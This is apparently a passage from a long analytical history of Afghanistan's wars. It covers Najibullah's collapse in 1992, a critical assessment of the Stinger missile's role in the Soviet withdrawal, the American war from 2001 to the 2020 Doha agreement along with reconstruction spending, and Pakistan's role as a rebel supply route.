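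Najibullah hired former guerrillas to guard roads and installations, and he paid larger militias to fight for him. The biggest was Abdul Rashid Dostum's mostly Uzbek force in the north. Najibullah also played down communism. A new constitution in 1987 allowed other parties, and according to Grau, he renamed his own the Homeland Party in 1988. He brought outsiders into the government but never gave them real power.

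Najibullah's rivals inside the regime were almost as dangerous as the mujahideen. In March 1990 his defence minister, Shahnawaz Tanai, a member of the Khalq faction, attempted a coup together with Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, one of the most radical mujahideen leaders. Loyal forces put it down with air and missile strikes. The separate ministries had made the war against the mujahideen harder to run, but they probably helped Najibullah survive the coup attempt.

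All of this depended on Soviet supplies. Grau estimates the aid at three to four billion dollars a year. A convoy of 600 trucks drove to the Soviet Union every week. Soviet transport aircraft began flying 15,000 tons of flour a month to Kabul during the withdrawal, and the airlift continued afterwards. The Soviets also supplied more than 300 Scud missiles, which partly made up for the departure of the Soviet air force. Rubin's figure of 26 percent for the Soviet share of the budget probably understates how much Najibullah needed Moscow if it leaves out most of the weapons, fuel and food.

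### The collapse of April 1992

In September 1991, after a failed coup had weakened Gorbachev, Moscow and Washington agreed to stop sending arms to either side from 1 January 1992. The Soviet government thus agreed to the cut-off before it dissolved, though Grau blames the new Russian state for abandoning Najibullah. When the Soviet Union broke up in December, most of the economic aid ended too. Kabul ran short of food and fuel, and Najibullah could no longer pay the militias as he had.

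Najibullah lost the north first. Early in 1992 he tried to strengthen Pashtun officers' control there, which alarmed Dostum and other non-Pashtun commanders. Dostum changed sides and joined forces with Massoud. By then Najibullah no longer had the means to outbid his rivals for commanders' support, and in March he announced that he would step down under a United Nations plan. Other generals and officials began making their own deals with the mujahideen, often along ethnic lines. In April Dostum's men stopped Najibullah at the airport as he tried to leave the country, and the mujahideen entered Kabul before the end of the month.

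Katz's *Lessons of the Soviet Withdrawal from Afghanistan* argues that Moscow could have avoided the collapse. More Soviet aid would very likely have kept Najibullah in power longer, given what he had managed with it since 1989. It is more doubtful that he could have lasted indefinitely. He had bought the loyalty of militias instead of building an army that could replace them, so he had to keep paying them for as long as he ruled, and the Soviet Union was running out of money to give him.

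Najibullah took refuge in the United Nations compound in Kabul. He was still there in September 1996, when the Taliban captured the city and killed him.

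## Whether Stinger missiles decided the Soviet war

Four months before the last Soviet soldier left, CBS News said that the Stinger, an American anti-aircraft missile, was "generally credited with having won the war" for the mujahideen. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* quotes the broadcast and Charlie Wilson, a congressman who had lobbied for aid to the mujahideen. Wilson argued that once Stingers made the helicopters useless, the Russians had to fight on foot, and nobody could beat the mujahideen on foot. The CIA's *First Sting*, a text about a painting of the first firing, similarly credits the missile with having "turned the tide of the war".

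In a 1999 article in *Political Science Quarterly*, the political scientist Alan Kuperman challenged the belief that Stinger missiles decided the Soviet war. Later critics, including Kunkle, draw heavily on his article.

### How the missile works

The Stinger is about five feet long and weighs about 35 pounds with its launcher. One person can fire it from the shoulder, and it finds aircraft by the heat they give off.

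The gunner first pushes a small battery unit into the grip. The unit powers the missile for about 45 seconds and releases argon gas, which chills the heat sensor in the nose so that it can detect an engine. When the sensor has found the target, the gunner fires. A small charge throws the missile clear of the gunner before the main motor takes it to more than twice the speed of sound. The missile tracks changes in the direction to the target and steers to cancel them, so that it heads for where the aircraft will be. Near the end it shifts its aim from the hot exhaust to the body of the aircraft, and the warhead explodes on impact.

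The Stinger needs no guidance after launch, so the gunner can take cover immediately. It can also hit an aircraft from the front or side, but not one flying much above 10,000 feet.

### Why earlier weapons had done badly

The mujahideen already had a heat-seeking missile, the SA-7. The CIA had chosen it because it was a Soviet design that nobody could trace to the United States. It worked best when fired from behind an aircraft, where the exhaust was hottest, and a helicopter could divert it by dropping burning flares. Kunkle puts its chance of bringing down an aircraft at about 3 percent.

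The condition of the missiles may explain part of that record. *Stinger missiles in Afghanistan* (LETHALFORCE, 2011), a post on an Indian defence forum, reproduces a sceptical 1989 study of the Stinger by Leonard Leshuk, an American who ran a medical aid project in rebel-held areas from 1985 to 1987. Leshuk says the CIA bought old SA-7s that Israel had captured from Arab armies and stored badly, and that the Afghans received very little training with them.

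Other weapons did no better. The operator of a British Blowpipe had to steer the missile all the way to the target, often from an exposed position, and a Pakistani intelligence source knew of no confirmed kill after a year of use. The CIA also sent about forty Swiss Oerlikon cannons, which at 1,200 pounds each were far too heavy for guerrillas in the mountains. Leshuk says nobody credited them with shooting down any Soviet aircraft.

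### Washington hesitates

The Stinger entered American service in 1981, and British special forces used it in the Falklands the next year. Supplying it to the mujahideen would end the pretence that the United States was staying out of the war. Pakistan's president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, worried that the Soviets would trace the missiles to his country, which all the American weapons passed through. American officials also feared that the Soviets would copy the technology. This fear was partly out of date. According to Slate, the Soviets had stolen design data from the Greek army, and Kunkle thinks they had the design by 1985. Senator Dennis DeConcini warned that an anti-American guerrilla could use a Stinger to turn a US aircraft "into a bright orange inferno" (Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*).

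In 1985, President Reagan changed the aim of American policy from making the occupation expensive to forcing the Soviets out, and the government approved supplying Stingers in 1986. According to Kunkle, it agreed to supply 250 launchers and 1,000 to 1,200 missiles a year. Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, distributed them. Pakistan would not let American instructors into the region, so its officers trained in the United States and then taught the Afghans, about twenty at a time, in three-week courses.

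### The first shots, September 1986

On 25 September 1986, a team led by Engineer Ghaffar, from Hekmatyar's party, fired the first Stingers at Mi-24 helicopter gunships near Jalalabad. Accounts of the result differ. Kunkle says five missiles destroyed three helicopters, while the CIA says the first three missiles brought down three. Weapons and Warfare lists only one Mi-24 lost that day.

The Soviets gave yet another account. In December, Lieutenant General Mikhail Sotskov told reporters that his side had registered the first use of a Stinger at the end of November. The missile hit an Mi-8 transport helicopter and left more than 50 holes in it, but the crew landed safely (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Confirm Afghan Rebel Use of Stinger Missiles*). Both sides had obvious motives, Sotskov to play down losses and the Americans to celebrate.

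### The case for a decisive weapon

The most famous figure for the missile's success is 269 aircraft from 340 firings, or 79 percent. Writers usually credit it to the US Army, though Military Machine attributes it to CIA assessments. The ISI recorded a similar rate of 75 percent, with about 140 hits from 187 missiles fired from the first firing until August 1987.

Soviet convoys and sweeps depended on Mi-24 helicopters, but after the Stinger arrived, observers noticed that the helicopters' crews were less willing to press an attack. Guerrillas sometimes left a vehicle or two in the open as bait while a Stinger team hid nearby. Jet pilots climbed above the missile's reach and bombed less accurately from there, and Soviet soldiers mockingly called them "kosmonauts". An American intelligence cable from 1987 concluded that the missile had changed the course of the war because Soviet gunships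 and bombers could no longer operate as before.

The CIA also says rebel morale "soared overnight". Abdul Qadir Momand, an Afghan American who fought with the mujahideen, told New Lines Magazine that the missiles were a "game changer" and that Afghan lives were saved because the helicopters stopped attacking many areas. He added that the missiles probably came too late.

### Counting the aircraft

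Leshuk estimated the success rate differently. He started from a claim, which he thought was too high, that all shoulder-fired missiles together brought down about 200 aircraft after the Stinger arrived. He attributed about 150 of these losses to the Stinger and divided by 800, his estimate of how many Stingers the mujahideen fired.

| | Figures supporting the missile | Sceptical figures |
|---|---|---|
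| Stingers fired in the war | 340 | about 800 (Leshuk) |
| Aircraft they brought down | 269 | at most about 150 (Leshuk) |
| Success rate | 79% | about 20% (Leshuk) |
| Soviet aircraft lost to all causes | about 1,400 by 1988 (American estimate) | 446 (official Russian figures) |

The 20 percent rate is unreliable because nobody knows how many missiles the guerrillas fired. If they fired only 340, Leshuk's figure of 150 aircraft would give a rate of 44 percent.

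The number of aircraft is easier to check. According to Leshuk, Western intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet and Afghan government air forces together lost 150 to 200 aircraft a year from 1985 to 1987, and fewer than 50 in 1988. If the 1986 losses were spread evenly over the year, at most about 300 aircraft were lost between the first Stinger firing and the end of 1988. The famous figure of 269 would be about nine-tenths of those losses, which include accidents. But resistance sources told Leshuk that heavy machine guns still brought down a large share of the aircraft, probably most, so a Stinger total much above 150 is hard to believe.

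The high figures came mostly from people who could not see what happened to the aircraft or who gained from a good result. Americans were not present at the firings. One British journalist reported a confirmed kill after seeing a missile explode near a helicopter more than 3,000 metres away. The helicopter trailed smoke and descended under control behind a ridge, but he did not see it crash. A hit also did not always destroy the aircraft, as the damaged Mi-8 shows.

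Leshuk says the guerrillas had to report hits to get more missiles, which encouraged them to exaggerate. But an American official told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that they only had to show they had fired the last one. The ISI wanted the supply to continue, and investigators later found that it had kept as many as 200 Stingers for itself. In the summer of 1987, the ISI estimated that the mujahideen were downing 1.5 aircraft a day with all their weapons. At that rate they would have downed nearly 550 in a year, more than the official total of Soviet aircraft losses for the entire war.

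The official Russian total has problems too, since it leaves out the Afghan government's aircraft, which the mujahideen also shot at, and Moscow did not want to publicize its losses. Leshuk was not neutral either, because he thought the Afghans needed boots, maps and cheap rockets more than sophisticated missiles. Raytheon, which makes the Stinger, says it has shot down more than 270 aircraft in four conflicts. This is hardly independent support for the Afghan figure, which would account for nearly all of those aircraft and leave almost none for the other three wars.

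Stingers shot down aircraft and were much better than the guerrillas' earlier missiles. But the total number of aircraft lost each year did not rise after the Stingers arrived, at least by Western estimates.

### Flares, height and darkness

A flat loss rate could mean that the missile made little difference. It could also mean that pilots stayed alive by taking fewer risks, in which case the Stinger limited what Soviet aircraft could do even when it hit nothing. A bomber that has to stay above 10,000 feet hits fewer of its targets, and a helicopter that stays at its base cannot cut off a retreat. Military planners call this virtual attrition, because the aircraft become less useful without being destroyed.

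There is good evidence that Stinger missiles changed Soviet helicopter tactics. Crews flew lower and more erratically, cut back their operations and passed risky missions to the Afghan air force. Even Safar Publishing, whose account calls the mujahideen "gangs", accepts that the missile forced Soviet commanders to rethink how they used helicopters. It adds that flying very low exposed the crews to heavy machine guns.

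The Stinger's effect was probably strongest from September 1986 to the summer of 1987. The existing flares rarely diverted a Stinger unless the crew released them continuously, so the Soviets introduced better ones. They also fitted missile warning systems, infrared beacons to disrupt the missile's sensor, and baffles to spread out the heat of the exhaust. Helicopters flew more often at night and close to the ground. Kuperman concluded that the mujahideen had almost stopped firing Stingers by 1988, according to the summary in the online encyclopaedia Knowledge (XXG). The French scholar Olivier Roy, whom Kunkle quotes, wrote that by 1989 the Stinger "could no longer be considered a decisive anti-aircraft weapon".

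The Soviets kept flying throughout the war. An American journalist photographed their helicopters at treetop height in 1987 and 1988. Many regional mujahideen commanders had only two or three Stinger launchers for thousands of square kilometres, so aircrews in most of the country were unlikely to face one. Other commanders saved their missiles to fight the Kabul government after the Soviets left, or kept them as status symbols.

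Leshuk also argues that air attacks were already falling. In a survey by the Swedish Committee for Afghanistan, a large aid organisation, about 53 percent of farmers who had stayed in the country said their villages were bombed or rocketed in 1985, compared with 38 percent in 1986 and 22 percent in 1987. Since the mujahideen had no Stingers for most of 1986, the missile cannot have started the decline.

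Leshuk says the decline continued at the same rate in 1987, which is true in percentage points. Proportionally, though, attacks fell by 28 percent in 1986 and 42 percent in 1987. The survey ended before the year did, so the 42 percent figure is too high by an unknown amount. The figures are still consistent with the Stinger having reduced the bombing further, as Momand remembers. The missile very probably changed how the Soviets flew for most of a year, and it may have spared many villages.

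The Stinger did much less to help the guerrillas attack. They captured no Soviet-manned base between the missile's arrival and the Soviet withdrawal. At Jalalabad in 1989, the guerrillas had many Stingers, but government aircraft still attacked them frequently.

### The date of Gorbachev's decision

Kuperman's best argument is that Gorbachev had decided to leave before anyone fired a Stinger in Afghanistan. Kalinovsky (2009) found in *A Long Goodbye* that by June 1985 Gorbachev had told an adviser he agreed a quick withdrawal was necessary. In October 1985 Gorbachev told Karmal that Soviet troops would be out by the summer of 1986. Karmal turned white and warned him that if the Soviets left now, they would have to send a million soldiers next time. Ghaffar's team fired its first missiles eleven months after this conversation.

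Critics of the Stinger story also point out that nobody mentioned the missile at the Politburo meeting of November 1986, where Gorbachev set a two-year deadline. This suggests that the leaders set the deadline for other reasons, but it does not show how the missile affected them in 1987. They may not have known they were facing it at the time of the meeting, because by Sotskov's account the army did not register its first Stinger until about two weeks later.

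Gorbachev also missed his first deadline by a wide margin. Kalinovsky writes that in 1985 he had decided to withdraw but had no plan, and the main withdrawal began only in May 1988. There is little sign in the Soviet discussions of early 1987 that the Stinger kept him from changing his mind in between, though it may have. The main worry at that time was whether Najibullah's government could survive.

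CIA analysts did not expect rising losses to drive the Soviets out. *U.S. Analysis of the Soviet War in Afghanistan* (Prados, 2001) summarises a CIA study of February 1987, which found that the costs of the war were growing but would probably not influence Soviet decisions on their larger aims. According to *Afghanistan and the End of the Cold War*, Soviet forces were still "securely entrenched" when the Geneva Accords were signed in April 1988.

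The Stinger therefore did not cause the Soviet decision to withdraw. At most, it made staying a little less attractive to leaders who already wanted to leave. In *Did Reagan Defeat the Soviets in Afghanistan?*, McNaughton claims that the American escalation after 1985 prolonged the war, but offers no direct evidence that it kept Soviet troops there longer.

### The missiles left over

The officials who had worried about losing control of the Stinger were right. In early 1987 Soviet special forces ambushed a mujahideen group near Kandahar and captured two launchers and four missiles. Another mujahideen group strayed into Iran with sixteen missiles, and Iran displayed several Stingers in a parade that September.

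Nobody is sure how many Stingers the United States supplied. Momand says 500, Leshuk thinks 1,000 is the best-documented figure, and other estimates run to 3,000. In the 1990s the CIA set aside $65 million to buy back unused missiles, with little success. American intelligence estimated in 2001 that the Taliban still had about 100, as the United States was preparing to send its own helicopters into Afghanistan.

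## The American war from quick victory to withdrawal agreement, 2001–2020

The Taliban still had Stinger missiles when American aircraft arrived over Afghanistan in October 2001, but the missiles had no noticeable effect on what followed. The United States was targeting al-Qaeda, which had killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania on 11 September. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, was living in Afghanistan under the Taliban's protection, and Mullah Omar refused to hand him over.

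### How the Taliban lost the cities

The Taliban ruled roughly nine-tenths of the country at the time. The rest belonged to the Northern Alliance, a coalition of mostly Tajik, Uzbek and Hazara groups. Massoud had led it until two al-Qaeda assassins posing as journalists killed him on 9 September.

The United States sent only about 110 CIA officers and a little over 300 special forces soldiers to Afghanistan that autumn. The CIA officers brought cash for Afghan commanders. The soldiers joined Alliance units, some of them on horseback, and used lasers and satellite positioning to guide bombs onto Taliban trenches.

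This worked so well because the Taliban were fighting as an army. They had to mass men along a front line to keep the Alliance out, which gave the bombers a target. If they scattered to avoid the bombs, the Alliance could advance through the gap. Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 9 November, and many Taliban commanders then changed sides or went home, as losers in Afghan wars had often done. Kabul fell on 13 November and Kandahar on 7 December. Bin Laden escaped to Pakistan from the mountains of Tora Bora, where the Americans had relied mostly on local militias to trap him.

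### The peace that left out the losers

In early December, with Kandahar about to fall, senior Taliban met Hamid Karzai, a Pashtun leader. A conference in Bonn had just chosen him to head an interim government. They offered to surrender the city if they could go home safely, and Karzai was willing. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, publicly ruled out any deal that let Mullah Omar go free. The Taliban's foreign minister turned himself in a few weeks later, and the Americans imprisoned him.

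No Taliban attended the Bonn conference. Several former officials now regard their exclusion as the original mistake, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office Congress created in 2008 to audit American aid. Douglas Lute, who coordinated Afghan policy in the White House under two presidents, said the exclusion began a slow process that ended with the fall of Kabul in 2021. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador to Kabul, thinks this is hindsight. The Taliban had more or less dissolved in 2002, and he doubts anyone could have known then that a defeated army still mattered politically.

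Karzai apparently did know, or at least followed the usual Afghan practice of letting beaten opponents come over. It is much less certain that a deal would have prevented the later war. Nobody has shown that Mullah Omar approved the offer, and some of the men who went home might have fought again anyway. But the refusal left Taliban leaders who wanted to stop fighting with little choice but prison or exile in Pakistan.

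### The strongmen

The Americans had won with infantry supplied by Afghan allies, so those allies' commanders ended up in charge of the provinces. In Kandahar, Karzai had agreed that a local commander acceptable to the Taliban would take over. But Gul Agha Sherzai, a former governor accompanied by American special forces, seized the governor's palace first and kept the job.

Sherzai then told the coalition who the enemy was. Nick Carter, a British general who served several tours in the country, told SIGAR that Sherzai "made us flatten a whole load of people he wanted to get rid of" by calling them Taliban. Carter thought this drove people into the insurgency. A serious weakness of fighting through local allies is that a foreign army can rarely check what they say about their neighbours.

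Some strongmen did keep order. The Americans paid, armed and trained Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar. The American general Dan Bolger thought Raziq kept his areas very secure because he killed anyone who crossed him. Many people accused Raziq of running a system of torture and secret killings. His methods resembled Abdur Rahman's on a smaller scale. The order he imposed depended on his staying alive, and the Taliban assassinated him in October 2018.

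The same tolerance extended to national politics. In 2017 Dostum, by then vice-president, was accused of kidnapping a rival and having him raped. He denied it and went briefly to Turkey. Courts sentenced seven of his guards, but he was later made a marshal.

### Iraq and the Taliban's return

The United States had about 10,000 troops in Afghanistan when it invaded Iraq in March 2003. Three years later it had about 20,000 in Afghanistan and well over 100,000 in Iraq. Lute told SIGAR that drones, special forces and combat brigades always went to Iraq first. James Dobbins, who had represented the United States at Bonn, described "several years of calculated neglect".

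Kate Clark, who studied the republic's dependence on aid, disagrees with Lute and Dobbins. She thinks Afghans probably "got off lightly" compared with Iraqis, because the American troops already there were doing harm by raiding on bad information and backing the wrong men. Her argument is persuasive about the south, where more soldiers working for Sherzai would have attacked more of his enemies. It applies less well to peacekeeping. The international force meant to provide security did not operate outside Kabul until late 2003, and until then Afghans elsewhere had only the strongmen to protect them.

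The Taliban reorganised in Pakistan and came back in strength from about 2005. The American military counted 27 suicide attacks in 2005 and 139 in 2006. British, Canadian and Dutch troops took over much of the south in 2006, expecting to support reconstruction, but faced the heaviest fighting their armies had seen for decades.

### The surge, 2009–2012

Barack Obama inherited a little over 30,000 American troops in January 2009 and roughly tripled the force in under two years. He sent about 21,000 more in his first months. On 1 December 2009 he announced another 30,000 and said they would start to come home in July 2011. Military Times' *Afghanistan war commission hears from vets as it tackles troop surge* (2025) puts the American peak at about 110,000. With some 40,000 allied soldiers, there were about five foreign troops for every thousand Afghans. That ratio was somewhat lower than the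 Soviets', but the Afghan forces fighting beside the Americans and their allies were larger.

The new troops went mainly to Helmand and Kandahar to clear the Taliban out of populated districts and hold those districts while the government brought in officials, police and services. In February 2010 thousands of Marines and Afghan soldiers took Marja, a farming area in Helmand. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander, promised that a "government in a box" would follow them. The government that came was small and slow, and Marja stayed dangerous for months.

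By 2012 the surge had pushed the Taliban out of much of central Helmand and the orchards and villages west of Kandahar, where they had been strong for years. But about 1,500 Americans died from 2009 to 2012, over half of all American deaths in the war.

Most of the gains lasted only while Americans were there to protect them. The Afghan army corps in Helmand collapsed in 2015, and the Marines had to return. In September 2015 the Taliban briefly captured Kunduz, the first city they had taken since 2001. According to the American military, the government controlled or influenced 72 percent of the country's districts in November 2015 and 54 percent by October 2018.

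Carter Malkasian, who later advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and wrote a history of the war, told SIGAR that by 2012 very few people still thought they could defeat the insurgency and leave the Afghan government in full control. As in the Soviet war, foreign troops could take almost any valley, but the government could not hold it without them. Taliban leaders could wait in Pakistan until the troops left.

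### What the money bought

Congress appropriated $148.2 billion for the reconstruction of Afghanistan between 2002 and June 2025, including about $3.5 billion after the withdrawal. The word "reconstruction" is misleading, because 60 percent of the money went to security, mainly the Afghan army and police. Another 24 percent went to governance and development, 11 percent to running American agencies and 5 percent to humanitarian aid.

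Fighting the war cost the United States far more than reconstruction did, at $763 billion according to SIGAR. In 2021, Brown University's Costs of War project put the total at $2.3 trillion, including expenses such as interest on war debt and care for veterans.

SIGAR identified between $26 billion and $29.2 billion of waste, fraud and abuse, or 18 to 20 percent of the reconstruction money. Only $594 million of this was proven fraud, and $1.3 billion was abuse of office. Almost all the rest was waste, meaning money that agencies spent on things that did not work or that nobody used. The largest items were $7.3 billion on fighting the opium trade, although Afghanistan still supplied over 90 percent of the world's opium in 2018, and $4.7 billion on stabilising districts after troops had cleared them. The air force also spent $486 million on twenty transport planes that barely flew, sixteen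 of which were sold for scrap at about six cents a pound.

The total depends on SIGAR's judgement of what counts as failure and on which projects it audited. Some of the aid lasted. In late 2024, three years into Taliban rule, SIGAR inspected 90 roads, schools, hospitals and other sites and found 78 working as intended. The aid built useful things in many places but won the US-backed government little loyalty.

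Much of the damage came from spending the money so fast. Nearly 40 percent of it came in the four budget years of the surge. The $16.6 billion for 2010 was about as large as the Afghan economy, although much of it went to foreign companies and never reached the country. In 2009 the American military began to call money a "weapons system", and according to SIGAR its commanders were often judged by how much they spent. A general in Helmand asked his superiors not to build him a $36 million command centre because he did not need it. Another general overruled him because Congress had already provided the funds. The centre was nearly finished seven months after the surge ended, and no one ever moved in.

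Afghans with the right connections could take a share at almost every stage:

- **Contracts.** In 2014 several families in the fuel business, including the Rahmanis, rigged bids to raise prices on American-funded contracts by more than $200 million. One Rahmani company bribed soldiers to sign for at least 11 million litres it never delivered. Two of the family bought their way into parliament.
- **Banks.** Kabul Bank, the country's largest private bank, lent depositors' money to fictitious companies that belonged to its shareholders, who included brothers of President Karzai and of his vice-president. About $982 million disappeared. American money for army and police salaries passed through the bank and helped to hide the hole.
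- **Roads.** American bases depended on Afghan trucking companies, which paid armed groups to let convoys through. Congressional investigators concluded in 2010 that some of this money probably reached the Taliban.

The road payments resemble those earlier kings made to the Ghilzais. But the Ghilzais kept the road open in return, whereas some recipients of American money used it to fight Americans.

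Corrupt Afghan officials were hard to prosecute because the United States also needed them. In 2010 Afghan investigators recorded Mohammad Zia Salehi, an aide to Karzai, asking for a bribe to obstruct an inquiry into a money-transfer firm. The firm's couriers had taken as much as $2.78 billion out of the country in about three years. Police arrested Salehi, but Karzai had him released within hours. The New York Times reported that the CIA was paying Salehi. Barnett Rubin, who had advised the State Department, told SIGAR that one part of American policy corrupted officials while other parts tried to fight corruption.

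As a result, villagers often had reason to avoid the government. The courts the Americans paid for were slow and corrupt, and women who went to them to escape violent husbands could be tried for adultery. Elections gave Afghans little control over their rulers. About 10 percent of eligible voters voted in the 2019 presidential election, after which the two leading candidates each held an inauguration. Aid was meant to make the government legitimate, but officials who depended on it had little need to please villagers.

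### The dead

More than 2,450 American service members died and over 20,700 were wounded, by SIGAR's count. The Star's *Panel studying US war in Afghanistan holds first public hearing* (2024) gives a lower figure of 2,238 deaths, probably because the two counts use different rules for which deaths to include. Allied countries lost more than 1,100 soldiers, including 457 from Britain and 158 from Canada.

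Far more Afghans than Americans died in the war. The Costs of War project estimates that by August 2021 it had killed about 69,000 Afghan soldiers and police, 46,000 civilians, and 53,000 Taliban and other insurgents. These figures are rough, especially for the insurgents, and exclude deaths from hunger or disease. On these estimates, about 28 Afghan soldiers and police died for every American servicemember.

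### Changing aims and announced deadlines

The United States first aimed to destroy al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and stop terrorists from using the country again. By April 2002 President Bush was comparing his plans to the Marshall Plan, which had rebuilt western Europe after 1945, and that December Congress passed a law calling for a representative, multi-ethnic government. In 2009 Obama narrowed the stated goal to al-Qaeda again, but he sent enough troops to try to build a working state in the south. American commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, but the war went on. In 2017 Donald Trump said the United States was killing terrorists and no longer building nations, but he kept paying for the Afghan state. The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to study the whole war, lists "strategic drift" in resources and ambitions among the themes of its 2025 interim report.

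Presidents also kept announcing when they would leave.

| Date | Announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Surge troops will begin to leave in July 2011 | They left on schedule, the last of them in September 2012 |
| November 2010 | Afghans will take over security everywhere by the end of 2014 | NATO ended its combat mission on time, but about 10,000 Americans stayed |
| May 2014 | Almost all American troops will leave by the end of 2016 | Obama dropped the plan after Kunduz fell, and about 8,400 stayed |
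| August 2017 | No timetable; several thousand more troops | Talks with the Taliban began in 2018 |

Critics of the deadlines argue that they showed the Taliban how long to wait and encouraged Afghan officials to steal while they could. This is plausible, and Gromov saw this among Afghan soldiers in the 1980s. But Trump dropped the timetable in 2017, and the government still lost ground over the next year. The Taliban had been fighting long before anyone set a date and could probably have guessed that the Americans would eventually leave.

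American voters did not force the withdrawal. In January 2002, 93 percent of Americans told Gallup that sending troops had not been a mistake. By February 2014 they were evenly split, with 49 percent calling it a mistake, and they remained so in July 2021. Three presidents kept the war going for those seven years while about half the public considered it a mistake. They could do so because the war placed little burden on most Americans. The army was all-volunteer, roughly 10 to 25 Americans died in the war each year after 2014, and warfighting cost an average of about $38 billion a year, a small fraction of one percent of the American economy.

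By the end, the war had become a light burden for a country the size of the United States, but the reason for fighting it had weakened even more. Bin Laden was dead, al-Qaeda had branches in several other countries, and no commander could say when the Afghan government would manage alone.

### The Doha agreement, February 2020

Zalmay Khalilzad, Trump's envoy, signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, the capital of Qatar, on 29 February 2020. The United States promised to withdraw all its troops, its allies' troops and its contractors within fourteen months. In the first 135 days it would cut its force from about 13,000 to 8,600 and leave five bases. It would also start lifting sanctions. Up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners would be freed by 10 March in exchange for up to 1,000 captives held by the Taliban.

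In return, the Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda or anyone else use Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies, and to stop such groups from training, recruiting or raising money there. They also agreed to begin talks with other Afghans on 10 March, with a ceasefire on the agenda.

The agreement's published text did not require the Taliban to stop fighting the Afghan army, or to reach a political settlement before the last Americans left. The Afghan government, a client of the United States, held most of the prisoners but took no part in the negotiations. SIGAR lists this exclusion among the causes of the government's later collapse. In 2001, when the Taliban had almost nothing to bargain with, the United States had refused to include them in a political settlement, but eighteen years later it negotiated directly with them.

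### Could a small force have stayed?

Some of the people who ran the war believe the United States gave up a position it could have kept. Neumann says the country ran out of political will but was not beaten. Andrew Natsios, who headed the American aid agency from 2001 to 2006, compares a small permanent force with the garrisons in Japan and South Korea. Hugo Llorens, a former head of the embassy, thinks the 2017 strategy could have brought the Taliban to a political settlement with more time. In September 2021 two of the most senior American generals, Mark Milley and Kenneth McKenzie, told Congress they had favoured keeping about 2,500 troops.

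Others told SIGAR that there was nothing to keep. Michael McKinley, ambassador from 2014 to 2016, remembers officials discussing an "eroding stalemate" and a possible collapse five years before it happened. The political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton thinks more of the same effort would only have caused more suffering. John Tierney, a former congressman, said that controlling the country would have taken 900,000 to a million troops. They were speaking after Kabul fell, when it was easy to sound certain, and those who wanted to stay had careers tied to the war.

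The comparison with South Korea is weak because American soldiers there guard a border and have no insurgency to fight. The low number of American deaths is also weak reassurance, because Americans stopped dying in combat after February 2020 only when the Taliban stopped attacking them under the Doha agreement. A president who abandoned the agreement would have had to expect attacks again. Before the agreement, Afghan forces suffered most of the losses. President Ashraf Ghani said in January 2019 that 45,000 of their members had been killed since he took office in September 2014, or about 10,000 a year. A small American force could stay only as long as enough Afghans were willing to replace those killed.

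American aircraft and a few thousand soldiers could probably have kept the Taliban out of Kabul and most other cities for several more years, as they had since 2015. That might have justified keeping them there if the aim was to prevent a Taliban government and keep watch on al-Qaeda. But their presence would not have made the countryside obey Kabul, and the government was slowly losing districts even with the Americans there. Malkasian found very little evidence that Afghan forces would have succeeded if the United States had never announced its departure. The pessimists have the better case that Washington could not have achieved its goal for most of the war, a stable government that could stand alone.

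### Where the official reviews stand

The last report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) is dated 3 December 2025 (Arroyo, 2025). The office closed at the end of January 2026.

The Afghanistan War Commission has a wider task, covering combat, intelligence and diplomacy as well as aid from June 2001 to August 2021. Its final report was due in August 2026, but on 20 August it published a third interim report instead, with no findings about the war (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026). By the end of July it had held 381 interviews with 307 people and begun drafting. About a third of the documents it had obtained arrived in 2026, and the CIA had refused to hand over some internal studies, offering briefings instead. *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026) announced a week after the interim report that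 Congress had given the commission until August 2027. *What's missing in the Afghanistan War Commission* argues that it has neglected accountability, including for the choice of warlords as partners and for possible war crimes by NATO forces.

The Pentagon is running a separate, narrower review of the 2021 withdrawal, ordered by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth. By April 2026, its panel had interviewed Milley, McKenzie and more than a dozen others and examined over nine million documents (KabulNow, *Pentagon Completes Key Phase of Afghanistan Withdrawal Review, Interviews Senior Officials*). Hegseth said in June that the review was nearly finished (Ariana News, *Hegseth says review of Afghanistan withdrawal nearing completion*, 2026). On 26 August, the panel's chairman, Sean Parnell, said his team had found relevant classified documents "stashed and hidden away in safes" (Killough, *Pentagon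 says 'highly relevant' classified documents concerning Afghanistan withdrawal were hidden*, 2026). He did not say what was in them or who had hidden them, and the review was still going on.

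## Pakistan as refuge and supply route, 1979–2026

The leaders of the mujahideen and later of the Taliban lived in Pakistan, where the army they were fighting could rarely reach them. They lost men and weapons in defeats inside Afghanistan, but they survived to plan the next campaign and could replace their losses with recruits who had trained in safety. Their fighters could also choose when to fight, resting across the border when things went badly and returning when they were ready. Meanwhile the occupying army still had to guard every road and town at full cost.

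### How American and Saudi weapons reached the mujahideen

Pakistan began helping Afghan rebels before the Soviet invasion. It had lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India in 1971. Two years later Mohammad Daoud took power in Kabul and championed Pashtunistan, a proposed Pashtun homeland that would have taken much of north-western Pakistan. In an essay for the National Security Archive, Steve Galster (1990) describes how Pakistan tried to keep Daoud off balance by arming Islamists who had fled from him. They included Hekmatyar and Burhanuddin Rabbani, who both later led mujahideen parties.

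In 1979 President Carter cut off military aid to Pakistan because it was secretly building a nuclear weapon. After the Soviet invasion, the Americans offered to restore the aid if Zia, Pakistan's military ruler, helped them arm the rebels. According to *The CIA's leaking pipeline*, a Philadelphia Inquirer investigation from early 1988, Zia agreed on condition that the ISI took charge of the weapons as soon as they reached Pakistan.

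The CIA bought most of the early weapons from China and sent them to Pakistani ports and airfields. A Pakistani army transport unit delivered them to Peshawar, where the ISI divided them among seven Afghan parties. The party leaders passed weapons to their commanders inside Afghanistan. According to *Anatomy of a Victory* (Coll, 1992), Saudi Arabia matched the American money and paid its share directly to the ISI.

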